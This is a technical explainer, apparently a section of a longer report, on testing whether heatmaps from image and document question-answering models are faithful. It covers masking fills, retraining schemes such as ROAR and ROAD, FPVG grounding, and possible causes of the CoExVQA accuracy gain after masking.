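| Random colours | The patch's pixels | A strong texture that documents rarely have |
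| Blur | Fine detail, including small text | The position and length of lines, and perhaps large headings |
| Token dropping | The patch, before the encoder processes it | A gap in the set of patches |
| Zeroed embedding | What the encoder stored at that position | An artificial vector, the same for every masked patch |
| Blocked attention | A later component's access to the embedding | Any copies of the content in other embeddings |

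Jain and colleagues tried three alternatives to black on ResNet-50: the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per image, and a random colour for each pixel. All three produced much the same bias. Blur produced less bias but didn't remove all the content, since people could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed. Englebert and colleagues prefer blur because flat colours create sharp artificial edges that might disrupt the prediction, but they concede that even blurred images may not match natural ones.

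The fill can also change the heatmap itself if the method for computing it relies on masking, as LIME does. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. On ResNet-50, the most relevant squares under one colour overlapped with those under another hardly more than randomly chosen squares would. Token dropping uses no fill colour, so it removes this source of disagreement.

A newer option is noise that matches the individual image. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the masked image as

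x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ N, where N = random noise · SD(x) + mean(x)

Here x is the image and M is the mask, which is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where noise replaces it. The noise has the same mean and spread of brightness as the image, so the masked image differs less from the original than it would with black squares. On a white page with black text, however, the noise would look like grey speckle rather than clean paper.

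In addition to using the noise, Formby and colleagues train their classifier on masked and unmasked versions of every image, jointly with the network that generates the masks. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers on five tasks. The method only works with a model built for it, so it can't test an existing one.

### Masking after the encoder

Zeroing a patch's embedding avoids having to choose a mask colour, but by then the encoder has already passed information between patches. Jain and colleagues note that a vision transformer does this at every layer.

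Suppose a page has four patches and only the first contains the sum. Let a single number stand for how much each patch's vector contains about the sum, and suppose that an attention layer makes each new vector from 70% of the patch's own vector and 10% of each of the other three:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the layer | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
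| After the layer, with patch 1 then zeroed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the layer, with patch 1's pixels blanked first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the first embedding leaves traces of the sum in the other three, and a later component may be able to use them, since trained layers can amplify a weak signal. Blanking the pixels before encoding removes the sum before it can spread to the other embeddings. Real encoders have many layers with learned weights, so the traces may be much stronger or weaker than in this example.

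Mixing also means that zeroing one patch's embedding can remove information from other patches. Zeroing patch 3 removes a trace of the sum, although nothing is written there. If accuracy falls after an embedding is zeroed, the model needed something stored at that position, but that information may have come from elsewhere on the page. A reader who sees the heatmap laid over the page will naturally assume that the information came from the position where it was stored.

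In the experiment with the true answer boxes, reusing only the original embeddings inside the box worked less well than encoding a page with only the answer visible. Some of the information the decoder needed may have been in embeddings outside the box. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the result is only weak evidence for this explanation.

### Retraining on masked images

If masked images confuse a model because they are unfamiliar, one remedy is to make them familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

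1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most relevant share of each image, for example 30%, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design on these images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images, and repeat for other shares and other heatmap methods.

If accuracy falls, the masked areas contained information that the rest of the image could not replace, because the new model was trained on images containing the fill. Jain and colleagues confirmed that training on masked images helps. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the squares missing, the masking test could distinguish the model's heatmap from a random one. For ViT-S with token dropping, retraining made almost no difference, which suggests it was unnecessary.

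Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight heatmap methods at five masking levels with three runs each. This required 120 trained models, so the paper used small images instead of ImageNet. Based on the training times and number of epochs that Indrehus and colleagues report, training a single CoExVQA model would take about 150 hours on one graphics processor. Testing one heatmap method at five levels with three runs each would take about 95 days.

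The more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model. If the mask always hides the invoice's total line, a new model trained on the masked images can learn to read the payment slip instead. Its correct answers would show that the page repeats the sum, but not that the original model ignored the total line. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* similarly acknowledges that when inputs are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR is therefore better at measuring what information remains in an image than what a given model used.

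### When the shape of the mask gives away the answer

Retraining also lets the new model learn from the shape of the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the mask covers it. A retrained model can then infer the side from the mask's position, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

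The shape of a mask can reveal a lot about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the masks alone, without any image pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images.

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

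Here x′ is the masked image after filling, C the correct class and M the shape of the mask. The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the class, which determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the shape is known, and this is what the test should measure. The second is the information the shape alone gives about the class. The third is what the shape would still add once the filled image is known. With a constant fill, the image reveals the shape, so the third term is zero and the second remains in full.

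Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses a fill that makes the mask's shape hard to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have brightness values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the diagonal ones 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the new value is 3.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.7. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so a model can't learn to detect the averaging.

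The new fill made the rankings of eight heatmap methods much more consistent. Without retraining, the correlation between the rankings from masking the most relevant pixels first and masking the least relevant first was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely under the new fill (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Testing one method then took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

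Two rankings can agree and both be wrong, and the mask's shape still influences ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed finished heatmaps, and although smoothing cannot add information about the model, the smoother heatmaps produced a lower average accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which normally counts as a better result. Researchers still use ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports it alongside the standard deletion and insertion curves because those curves can leak information through the mask's shape.

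In document VQA, a mask's shape can indicate where to look, though it can't spell out a name or a date. CoExVQA is especially vulnerable to this because the component that receives the masked embeddings only locates the answer. If the retriever map determines which patches stay unmasked, their outline may itself hint at the answer's location.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, tries to make masks familiar without teaching the model what their shapes mean. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on images with randomly placed masks, which have nothing to do with any heatmap. One copy can therefore serve to test every heatmap method. In the test itself, the method masks only a random part of the marked area and never more of the image than the copy met in fine-tuning:

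share of the marked area masked = min(α, β · N / s)

N is the number of patches in the image, s is the number in the marked area, α is the share of the marked area the analyst would like to mask, and β is the largest share of the image masked in fine-tuning. If N = 512, s = 200, α = 50% and β = 10%, the analyst would like to mask 100 patches but can mask at most 51, about 26% of the marked area.

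To check the method, Zheng and colleagues took heatmaps and replaced more and more of them with noise, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. They then compared it with the ranking from each test. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of a ResNet, with masks inside the marked area, −1 means the correct ranking and +1 its exact reverse:

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 0.81 | −0.97 |
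| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial masking without fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest heatmaps as the best, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to leakage and possibly incomplete training. Ordinary masking failed on one dataset but ranked heatmaps correctly on the other, and also did so for a text model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Analysts therefore have to check for missingness bias with each model and task.

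F-Fidelity has two drawbacks for a model like CoExVQA. It tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, which is closer to the original than a newly trained model but not identical to it. It also limits the mask size, which is the more serious problem. Masking half of CoExVQA's overlap patches barely changed its accuracy, so a test that allowed only small masks would probably have found no reliance on those patches.

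A developer can avoid the first drawback by including random masks in the original training, so that the analyst tests the same model that people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) took this approach with RoBERTa, a text model, and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. It doesn't help with models that others have already trained.

### The zeros in the document experiment

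In the CoExVQA experiment, only the answer projector receives masked input, so any missingness bias has to act by misplacing the answer box.

A heatmap score of zero is close to values the model processed throughout training, because the retriever map, the heatmap's training target, is close to zero on more than half of the page. The gate must therefore have learned to handle very low scores. A low score on a line of relevant text, or a page on which almost nothing scores high, was less common in training.

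Indrehus and colleagues don't state what value replaces the masked embeddings, but zero is most likely. An encoder would hardly ever produce a vector of 768 zeros, and nothing in the training procedure they describe would have introduced one. An average embedding from other images, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues used in their tests, would probably have been closer to the projector's training inputs.

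Zeroed patches also still affect the calculation, because the answer projector passes all the patches through two further attention layers and then combines them using weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant patch gets an attention score of 5 and 200 masked patches each get a score of 0. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the relevant patch receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 200), or about 43% of the weight, and the masked patches share the other 57%. If the test had blocked attention to the masked patches instead, the relevant patch would have received all the weight. The zeros can therefore shift the box even if the content they replaced was useless.

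As a partial check, zeroing the embeddings of the remaining patches did not lower accuracy, so zeros do not always disrupt the projector. But those patches probably include most of the blank paper, where the projector may have learned to pay little attention to any vector, and zeros in the middle of the text could be more disruptive. The part of the accuracy drop that came from changing the overlap patches' scores alone is therefore the least likely to be an artefact. It would take a run with a different fill for the embeddings to tell how much of the rest is due to the lost content.

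## What does a gain after masking supposedly irrelevant patches show?

When Indrehus and colleagues masked all the remaining patches and their embeddings, CoExVQA's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 35.7%. The gain supports the claim that the task did not need those patches, at least on balance, since the model answered more questions correctly without them. It is also evidence that the model had been using them. If the model had been ignoring them, its accuracy would have stayed the same, but at least 106 answers changed.

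Saying that the model "uses" a patch means only that the patch influences its answer. The price of one item on an invoice isn't evidence of the total, but it can still shift the model's answer box away from the total line.

### The case for a good separation

Indrehus and colleagues see the gain as a sign that the model has learned to separate relevant regions from irrelevant ones. In their favour, the overlap patches depended partly on CoExVQA's own heatmap. If the heatmap had left much of the useful evidence outside the overlap, masking the outside should have removed that evidence and lowered accuracy. Instead, the model answered more questions correctly from the overlap patches alone than from the whole page. Measured by accuracy, this is a negative sufficiency score, which is normally a good result for a heatmap.

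Their argument also assumes that a model without this ability would have done worse under the mask, which doesn't follow. Suppose the invoice contains ten sums, two of which are copies of the total. One model can't tell the sums apart and picks one at random, so it is right 20% of the time. If an analyst masks five of the eight wrong sums, the model picks from the remaining five and is right 40% of the time. Another model always recognises the total, so it is right 100% of the time with or without the mask. Only the model that can't tell relevant sums from irrelevant ones gains from the masking.

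A gain requires a masking method that can separate relevant patches from irrelevant ones. In the document experiment, CoExVQA's heatmap and the retriever map together determined the mask, so the gain doesn't show how much CoExVQA's heatmap contributed.

### The opposite reading: FPVG

FPVG, short for Faithful & Plausible Visual Grounding, treats a changed answer as a bad sign. Reich and colleagues designed it for models that receive an image as a set of detected objects. It runs the model three times on each question, with all the objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. Human-readable annotations, not the model's own heatmap, determine which objects are relevant. For question j, the test is:

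FPVGⱼ = (answer with all = answer with relevant) AND (answer with all ≠ answer with irrelevant)

Only one of the four possible outcomes counts as good grounding:

| Answer with only relevant objects | Answer with only irrelevant objects | Grounding | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Good | The model relied on the relevant objects |
| Same | Same | Bad | The model ignored the image, or either set was enough |
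| Different | Different | Bad | Irrelevant objects had influenced the answer |
| Different | Same | Bad | The model relied on irrelevant objects |

If an answer changes when only the relevant objects are left, Reich and colleagues infer that the model has switched to different evidence, presumably from irrelevant objects to relevant ones. The test doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so even a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as bad grounding.

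This reading fits what a user needs from a heatmap. Suppose CoExVQA's heatmap marks the total line on an invoice, but the model answers 985.50, the price of one item. When the patches outside the marked area are masked, the model answers 1,240.00, the correct total. Masking improves the accuracy score, but the user sees the answer from the unmasked run. For that answer, the heatmap was plausible because it marked the right line, but unfaithful because it left out a patch that changed the answer.

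A model's answers can also be less reliable when its grounding is poor. In one experiment, Reich and colleagues tested an attention-based model, UpDn, on questions whose usual answers differed from those in its training data. It gave 0.77 correct answers for every wrong one when its grounding was good, compared with 0.43 when it was bad.

### Higher accuracy with poor grounding

Reich and colleagues ran FPVG on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs that records which objects each question concerns. With their main object detector, an image had 91 detected objects on average, of which 5 counted as relevant and 62 as irrelevant. They left out the others because these overlapped too much with a relevant object to count as irrelevant, but not enough to count as relevant. The following results cover about 110,000 questions per model:

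| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Well-grounded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.20% | 58.12% | 44.33% | 22.59% |
| MCAN | 65.78% | 67.30% | 44.62% | 26.37% |
| OSCAR+ | 69.96% | 71.79% | 50.24% | 26.37% |
| MMN | 68.23% | 64.37% | 43.93% | 28.22% |
| UpDn with VisFIS training | 60.01% | 63.71% | 43.25% | 32.58% |
| VLR | 57.39% | 61.29% | 35.99% | 36.23% |

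A model can gain accuracy after masking even when its grounding is poor. Like CoExVQA, the transformers MCAN and OSCAR+ gained accuracy when the irrelevant objects were removed, but only about 26% of their questions counted as well grounded. MCAN answered 45.6% of all questions correctly despite bad grounding, which is more than two thirds of its correct answers.

A model with good grounding can also gain from masking. Of the ten models and variants that Reich and colleagues tested, the three with the best grounding had the three largest gains, between 3.5 and 3.9 percentage points. One of them was VLR, which was designed to prioritize grounding over accuracy. A model that uses relevant objects well may benefit most when masking removes competing information. However, MMN lost almost four points but had slightly better grounding than MCAN.

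Removing the irrelevant objects also explains little of the low grounding scores. In a related experiment with six models on a smaller version of GQA, 62% to 82% of answers stayed the same when only the relevant objects remained, but just 15% to 38% of questions were well grounded. For every model, most failures occurred because the answer also stayed the same when only the irrelevant objects remained.

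Errors in the annotations may account for some failures. In an example from Reich and colleagues, a question asks about a football player's jersey. If the annotation marks only one player, others in the same jersey count as irrelevant, but the model can still answer correctly from them. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found a more general problem in its GQA experiments, where the detected objects contained all the relevant information for only 26% to 27% of test questions. When it matched objects to annotations by position, as FPVG does, more than half of the supposedly relevant objects in the training data were irrelevant.

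The CoExVQA experiment already includes the three kinds of run that FPVG compares, with the overlap patches in place of the relevant objects. The model answered about 1,661 questions correctly with all patches, 1,767 with only the overlap patches and 866 with only the remaining patches. These published totals are possible whether all 1,661 correct answers met both FPVG conditions or none did, so finding out how many did would require the answers to each question.

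### How both readings can be right

The two readings concern different parts of the model. A model can identify the relevant evidence correctly while other evidence still affects its answer.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, observed this with whole images. They took questions about a single image and added up to five distractor images that don't help answer the question. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, Qwen2.5-VL picked the relevant image 99.4% of the time with five distractors, but its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 36.4%. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in every position on the list.

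With a more lenient score, the distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by an average of 13.1 percentage points across five collections. Telling the model which image mattered recovered only 2.3 of those points. Removing the other images after the model had picked the right one fully restored its accuracy.

CoExVQA behaved similarly. Zeroing the remaining patches' heatmap scores, which labels them irrelevant, lowered its accuracy by 0.0121, and the gain appeared only when their content was removed as well. The heatmap might therefore distinguish relevant from irrelevant patches reasonably well while the answer projector, which places the answer box, responds to both. In that case the team would be right that the heatmap finds relevant evidence, and FPVG would be right that irrelevant evidence affects the answers. The second point matters more for faithfulness, which depends on the connection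 between the heatmap and the answer.

The remaining patches that rank high in CoExVQA's heatmap are an important exception. Suppose the heatmap marks the item price but the retriever map doesn't, and the model answers 985.50. If the answer improves when the test masks the price as supposedly irrelevant, the heatmap was faithful, because it marked the patch that led to the wrong answer. To tell how often this happened, the team would have to mask the remaining patches in two separate groups, those the heatmap ranks high and those it ranks low.

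### What could have caused CoExVQA's gain?

A natural explanation for the gain is that masking removes distracting text. Business documents often contain several dates, names or sums that could answer a question, and masking the wrong ones leaves fewer to confuse the model. *Loud and Clear* (Jo, Jang and Mo, 2026) describes a model that was asked to list terms from one table on a page but listed terms from another. After the researchers painted everything outside the relevant regions white, the model listed the right ones.

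On SciEGQA, one of the team's two document collections, this treatment raised accuracy from 79.98% to 82.01%, about as large a gain as CoExVQA's. The gains tended to be larger when the relevant regions took up less of the page, as expected if the rest of the page was distracting. But the team chose the regions using the dataset's record of where the evidence was, so the white areas also gave the model information about where to look.

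Masking can also help a model that can't locate the answer, because it leaves fewer places for the answer box. CoExVQA's boxes cover less than 3% of the page on average. Suppose a box covers exactly 3% and the model places it at random, so it finds the answer on about 3% of questions. If masking confines the box to 40% of the page, and this area contains 77% of the answers, the chance rises to 0.77 × 3/40, or 5.8%. Over the 2,601 questions that originally had an ANLS of 0, the model would find about 72 more answers.

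That is close to the actual gain of 106 correct answers, even though the model hasn't become any better at recognising evidence. The real effect is probably smaller, because CoExVQA doesn't place its boxes at random and sometimes misreads the text inside them. Nothing keeps the box within the unmasked area, either.

The retriever map may also have given the model a hint. ColSmol-500M, the search model behind the map, had processed both the page and the question before the test. With m equal to 1 for overlap patches and 0 for the others, the masked model computes its answer box as

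b = P_A(gate(m ⊙ E, m ⊙ H), Q)

where E stands for the patch embeddings, H for the heatmap, Q for the question and P_A for the answer projector. Since m depends partly on the retriever map, the masked run combines two models, whereas CoExVQA normally works without the retriever. The gain might show that ColSmol-500M knows something about the page that CoExVQA doesn't.

The heatmap-only run is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. That run applied the same m to the heatmap scores, so the gate received the same hint, but accuracy fell. The hint could still have raised accuracy through the embeddings, where the contrast between zeroed and intact patches is much stronger.

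The zeros themselves could also have changed the size or position of the answer box. CoExVQA's accuracy depends on box size, so it might then rise for reasons unrelated to the masked content. Zeros don't raise accuracy everywhere, since masking half of the overlap patches and their embeddings lowered it slightly. But replacing blank paper with zeros could have a different effect from replacing text with them.

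Huynh and colleagues tested whether the distractors' content mattered by replacing them with black images of the same size. On average over three models, five real distractors lowered accuracy by 13.3 points and five black images lowered it by 3.2, so about three quarters of the loss came from the distractors' content. A similar comparison for CoExVQA would replace the remaining patches with several kinds of neutral content.

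The earlier significance calculations suggest that chance in the choice of questions is the least likely explanation for the gain. However, another training run might produce a model without the gain.

The steady rise in accuracy from dose to dose makes a fluke in one run less likely, but it doesn't help to choose between the other causes. Masking more patches removes more distractors, leaves fewer places for the box, strengthens the retriever's hint and adds more zeros. The following measurements would separate them:

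| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed distractors | Restore the masked text and the masked blank paper in separate runs | The gain disappears when the text returns, but not when the blank paper does |
| Fewer places for the box | Leave all patches unmasked, but move any box outside the overlap area to the nearest place inside it | Moving the boxes produces most of the gain |
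| Hint from the retriever map | Choose the mask with CoExVQA's heatmap alone | The gain disappears |
| Effect of the zeros | Use average embeddings, or block attention to the masked patches | The gain depends on the method, and the boxes change size with it |
| Chance | Train the model again with several random seeds | The gain appears in some models and not in others |

Another useful test would be to swap the masks of two questions about the same page. If a mask made for a question about the date also helps the model find the total, it probably helps by separating print from blank paper. If only the mask made for the question about the total helps, the gain depends on the question.

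The gain may have more than one cause, so the analyst also needs to inspect the boxes on questions that changed from wrong to right. If the original boxes were mostly on competing sums and dates, distractors would be the best explanation. If they were on blank paper or scattered across the page, the mask more likely helped by restricting the search.

### Cropping, blanking and whitening

The way an analyst removes the rest of the page can determine whether the score rises. The ordinary Pix2Struct model scored an ANLS of 0.77 with the full page. When Indrehus and colleagues supplied the true answer region, cropping the page to it gave 0.87, while blanking everything outside it gave 0.54, although the relevant text was the same.

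The score rose with cropping and fell with blanking, but neither result alone shows whether the model needed the rest of the page or was distracted by it. Cropping also enlarges the text, and blanking leaves it small on an unfamiliar-looking page. The full-page model had another advantage because it could divide the page into as many as 4,096 patches, compared with 512 in the other two tests. With 512 patches, its score would probably have been lower, which would make cropping look even better and blanking less harmful.

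Jo and colleagues controlled for this by giving the model about the same number of visual tokens in each test. These are the vectors through which an image reaches the language model, so their number limits how much detail it receives. Whitening kept the relevant regions at their original size and position, while cropping presented them as separate images:

| What the model received | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
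|---|---|---|
| Full page | 79.98% | 55.24% |
| Page with everything else whitened | 82.01% | 56.05% |
| Crops of the relevant regions | 81.45% | 51.55% |
| Full page and crops | 83.73% | 52.62% |

Whitening is the most direct test of removal here because it doesn't enlarge anything. It produced a gain on both collections, but the gain on ViDoRe-v3 was only about 12 of 1,488 questions. Cropping improved results on one collection and worsened them on the other. The team inspected individual cases and found that crops could lose captions and the connection between a heading and the text below it. Such text may not contain the answer, but the model can use it to identify which table or figure the question is about.

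*HierDoc* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, also benefited from the rest of the page. Adding selected regions to the full pages improved its answers more than adding the same number of random regions. But removing the full pages and keeping only the selected regions, as crops and extracted text, lowered accuracy by 5.5%. The selected regions may have missed some evidence, or the system may have needed their surroundings to interpret them. Text outside a marked region may therefore be useful even if the region is well chosen.

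### Keeping only selected parts of the page

Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering*, turned this kind of masking into a method for answering questions. Their system, EaGERS, requires no additional training and works in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, receives the page and the question and describes where to find the answer.
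2. The system divides the page into a grid, and three other models measure how closely each cell matches the description.
3. The system keeps the best 30% of the cells, chosen by majority vote, and blacks out the rest.
4. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers the question again from the masked page, without the description.

The team tested two grids on the validation part of DocVQA. They also tried enlarging the visible area by a margin of 15%:

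| Visible area | Margin | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | – | 71.17% | 0.8290 |
| 30% of 25 cells | None | 64.20% | 0.7525 |
| 30% of 50 cells | None | 66.67% | 0.7794 |
| 30% of 25 cells | 15% | 72.72% | 0.8252 |
| 30% of 50 cells | 15% | 74.50% | 0.8331 |

With the margin, both grids had higher accuracy than the whole page. Without it, both did worse, probably because some answers lay across the edge of a cell. A strip of the page that looks irrelevant may, for example, contain the last digit of a sum. A small change in the mask's outline turned a gain of 3.3 points into a loss of 4.5.

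This gain also seems to differ from CoExVQA's. If 3.3% of the questions had gone from an ANLS of 0 to an exact answer, the average ANLS would have risen by 0.033, but it rose by only 0.004. Perhaps the mask mostly turned nearly correct answers into exact ones, for instance by removing a neighbouring word that the model used to include. Or it may have corrected many answers while making others that had earned partial credit worse. With 25 cells and a margin, accuracy rose by 1.6 points while ANLS fell. In CoExVQA, the two scores rose by similar amounts, so the model seems to have found answers it had previously missed.

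EaGERS also used three other models to choose the visible cells, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had already seen the whole page when it wrote its description. Hormazábal and colleagues didn't report a run with randomly chosen cells or with cells chosen for another question, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

The visible cells show which part of the page the model could use for its second answer, but they don't explain the answer it would have given from the whole page. The higher accuracy means the two answers differed on at least 3.3% of the questions.

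### Gains from the wrong regions

An older experiment shows that a gain can be misleading without a control. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied HINT and SCR, which train a model to respond more strongly to image regions that people consider relevant. Both had considerably raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that guesses from the wording therefore does badly on it, and researchers had taken the gains as evidence of better grounding.

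The team retrained the same models with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions scored highest. In others they used random scores, either fixed throughout training or replaced after every pass through the data. Without any of this training, the model's accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions emphasised in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
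|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, kept throughout | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, replaced after every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between these versions were not statistically significant, and any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the training helped mainly by making the model forget habitual answers. Its accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Test accuracy also fell on an ordinary collection, where habitual answers remain useful.

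To check this explanation, they dropped the regions altogether and trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the questions, while it kept learning the correct answers. This raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

Later work partly qualifies this result. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* argues that many training questions were unsuitable for teaching grounding, because only 30% of those in its GQA experiments came with all the relevant visual information. Methods such as HINT may therefore have had less chance to improve grounding than their designers assumed.

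But higher accuracy doesn't imply better grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) tested LXMERT on a version of GQA with unfamiliar answer patterns. It answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, but only about a third of those correct answers were well grounded as measured by FPVG.

Unlike HINT and SCR, which change how a model learns, masking changes the input to a trained model, so forgotten habits can't explain CoExVQA's gain. Shrestha and colleagues could reject the original explanation for the gains from HINT and SCR only because they repeated the procedure with regions that should not have helped. Swapping masks between questions would provide the same kind of control for CoExVQA.

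### Reading inside and outside results together

The table below combines the results of masking inside and outside the area that a heatmap marks. "Unchanged" means that few answers changed, because accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. The interpretations assume that each rise or fall differs clearly from the effect of masking a random area of the same size.

| Inside masked | Outside masked | Likely reading |
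|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The model needs evidence inside the marked area and responds little to the rest. This is the best result for the heatmap. |
| Falls | Rises | The marked area contains evidence the model needs, but the rest also affects its answers. CoExVQA's runs with masked embeddings fit this pattern, although they did not mask the heatmap's whole marked area. |
| Falls | Falls | The model needs evidence from both areas, so the heatmap is incomplete, or the mask itself does damage. |
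| Unchanged | Unchanged | Each area contains enough evidence, as with the two copies of the invoice total, or the model answers without the image. |
| Unchanged | Falls | The heatmap misses evidence the model needs. |
| Unchanged | Rises | The model doesn't need the marked area, and patches outside it are leading to wrong answers. The heatmap misses their influence. |
| Rises | Falls | The marked area leads to wrong answers, while useful evidence lies outside. The heatmap may be faithful for the wrong answers but is incomplete. |
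| Rises | Unchanged | The marked area leads to wrong answers. The heatmap may still be faithful, because it marks what influenced them. |
| Rises | Rises | Both areas contain distractors, or the mask itself helps the model. |

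## Which tests give stronger evidence?

The CoExVQA experiment recorded only how well the answers matched the references, so it can't show how often one wrong answer replaced another. It also chose its masks with two maps at once, so it can't show how much the model's own heatmap contributed to the results. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 each avoid some of these problems, and an analyst could combine them in a stricter test of the same model.

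### Scoring the model's own response

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tested heatmaps without using reference answers. Their heatmap adds up how much each image patch contributes directly to the scores from which the model picks its next word. They removed the top 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels, or restored the same pixels on a blank canvas, and measured how probable the model still found its original response. They then placed the result on a scale between the blank and the original image:

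score = 100 · (ℓ(masked) − ℓ(blank)) / (ℓ(original) − ℓ(blank))

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the response. If ℓ is −0.3 with the original image, −1.3 with a blank one and −0.6 with the mask, the score is 70. Like the share of accuracy kept above the floor, the score accounts for what the model can do without the image.

The results for 1,000 photographs from COCO Caption, a collection of images with descriptions, include the following:

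| Heatmap | 5% removed | 15% removed | 30% removed | 5% restored | 15% restored | 30% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | −0.1 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 16.0 |

Removing the top 5% of pixels in the Saliency-R1 heatmap lowered the score by 29 points, but restoring them raised it very little. A description usually covers the whole scene, so a small area can't support it alone. On another dataset, OpenPSG, every heatmap scored below zero with 5% restored, and AttnLRP scored −11.8. The model assigned its response a lower probability with a few fragments of the image than with no image at all, which may be a case of missingness bias.

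The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 points the model would lose with a random 5% of the pixels. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a map of direct contributions may be less faithful than one from a slower method.

They then trained a model by rewarding it when its heatmap fell inside boxes that people had drawn, and the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose from 19% to 30%. Agreement with human boxes measures plausibility, although they treat it as a sign of faithful reasoning. The deletion and insertion results come from a model without this training, so those results don't show whether the heatmap is faithful after training.

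Models that write out their reasoning are harder to test, because a mask can change the reasoning as well as the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, therefore let the model write its reasoning and answer once, and then held this text fixed. Their test of image patches works like this:

1. Rank the patches by their heatmap scores and divide them into up to 20 groups of about equal size.
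2. Replace the highest-ranked group with the same part of a blurred copy of the image.
3. Encode the whole image again, so that the other patch embeddings contain nothing from the sharp version of the replaced patches.
4. Compute how probable the fixed text is with this image, and continue with the next group.

This test needs no reference answer, so it also covers questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, the team's heatmap, VTRACE, had an area under the deletion curve of 0.398, compared with 0.424 for the best of seven other methods. On questions the model answered correctly, the areas were 0.333 and 0.377.

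When an analyst holds the text fixed and the reasoning already contains "the total due is 1,240.00", the model can repeat the sum in its final answer without the image. Blurring the sum in the image then mainly affects its first mention, and an average over hundreds of tokens may hide the effect. The analyst could score the first mention separately.

Yuan and colleagues also force their curves to move in one direction. If the probability rises during deletion, they keep the earlier, lower value:

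| Groups blurred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Recorded | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

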